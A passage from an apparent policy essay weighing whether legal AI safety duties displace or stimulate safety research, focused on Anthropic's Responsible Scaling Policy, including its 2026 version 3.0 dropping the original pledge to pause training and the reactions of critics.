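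It is hard to attribute this growth to legal duties, because most of it came before the EU's duties for model providers began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. Non-technical work seems to have grown faster around 2023, when governments took up the subject, but a straight line from 2010 to 2025 also fits the figures well. The count also probably misses many of the people most relevant to the argument, because it covers organisations that work on AI safety but not the lawyers and compliance officers whom developers hire.

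Money is even harder to trace. The low success rate for the UK institute's Alignment Project grants suggests that many scientists still want to work on alignment and that there is too little money to fund them all. But some applications may have been weak, so the success rate alone does not show how many good researchers went without funding.

Some well-known researchers have left companies for government, and some officials have left the AI Office for the UK institute. No public dataset seems to track such moves across the field, and a few prominent cases are not enough to establish a trend. Job titles would not show whether compliance has displaced research either, since a researcher can keep the same job and spend half the week answering a regulator's questions.

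Anthropic's policy contains rare direct evidence of how people spend their time. The company originally had to carry out a full assessment of its models at least every three months. In October 2024 it extended this to six, because the shorter schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations. Anthropic had set the rule itself and could change it in one revision. A legal timetable could easily have the same effect, but a company would need legislators or officials to change it.

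Disappointing results explain one apparent case of displacement better than compliance does. Seth and Sankarapu report that leading developers other than Anthropic, notably Google DeepMind, have become less ambitious about working out how models function internally, and they see this as part of a wider retreat from verification. But DeepMind changed course after an elaborate method did worse than simple probes, and scientists often abandon an approach for that reason without any regulator involved.

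To tell whether compliance work has replaced safety research or been added to it, a researcher would have to compare developers just above and just below a legal threshold, such as California's $500 million in annual revenue, before and after the duties began. Very few developers are close to the threshold, and companies do not publish the necessary records of how safety staff spend their time. A fall in published papers would not prove that compliance had displaced research, because a company may also stop publishing to keep its methods from competitors.

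### Legal duties and Anthropic's pause pledge

The opposite view is that legal duties help research. A company that must use the best available methods has to pay somebody to develop and apply them. It must also disclose results it might have preferred to keep private, and it cannot cancel the duty when a competitor gets ahead. *Minimum Viable Ethics* argues from the history of privacy and civil rights law that the threat of liability can turn "nice to have" practices into "must haves".

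Anthropic's experience supports the point about demand, because a requirement led to new research. Anthropic (2026) says that, to meet its own safety standard, it developed increasingly accurate filters against chemical and biological misuse. Testers can count how many dangerous requests get through such filters, so the example also fits the premise that effort follows what people can check. Nobody has shown that a requirement would do as much for the study of hidden goals.

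The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this voluntary commitment after 29 months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research centre GovAI, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update so far.

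Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds:** its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests do not establish that the risk is high, and laboratory trials take so long that a more powerful model is available before they finish.
- **Politics:** governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to growth and competition.
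- **Limits on what one company can do:** the strongest safeguards may require collective action. RAND considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

The policy also argues that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider the change also reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

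Anthropic kept a narrower promise. It will delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. Both conditions for a delay depend on Anthropic's own judgement of its rivals, and neither would apply in a close race with careless competitors, where the original pledge would have mattered most.

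Critics felt misled, and one person recalled in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises by any developer worthless. Calling them worthless goes too far, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. But the company could rewrite its promise, and did so when keeping it became burdensome. It issued another version in April and updated the policy's web page again in May.

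Anthropic complained of too little regulation. It did not blame compliance for its decision or suggest that paperwork had taken its researchers' time. This is the company's own account, and it has an interest in blaming circumstances for a decision that also helps it compete. Even so, the episode is not evidence that legal duties displaced a more serious commitment.

Anthropic's experience gives more support to the case for legal duties. By February 2026 the EU and California required the company to have a safety framework, and it could not escape that requirement by revising its own policy. It uses separate documents to meet legal duties that go beyond the policy. However, no American law required the pause, and under the EU's Code Anthropic still decides which risks it can accept.

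A legal duty to pause would have applied to Anthropic's competitors too, which answers its complaint about acting alone, but the thresholds would have remained uncertain. An official with the same ambiguous biology results would have to choose between stopping a model that might be harmless and allowing one that might be dangerous. Anthropic says that in such cases it assumed the worst and added the safeguards, and a law could require every developer to do the same. Companies would then have a commercial reason to pay for better tests, because they could drop the extra safeguards only if they had better evidence.
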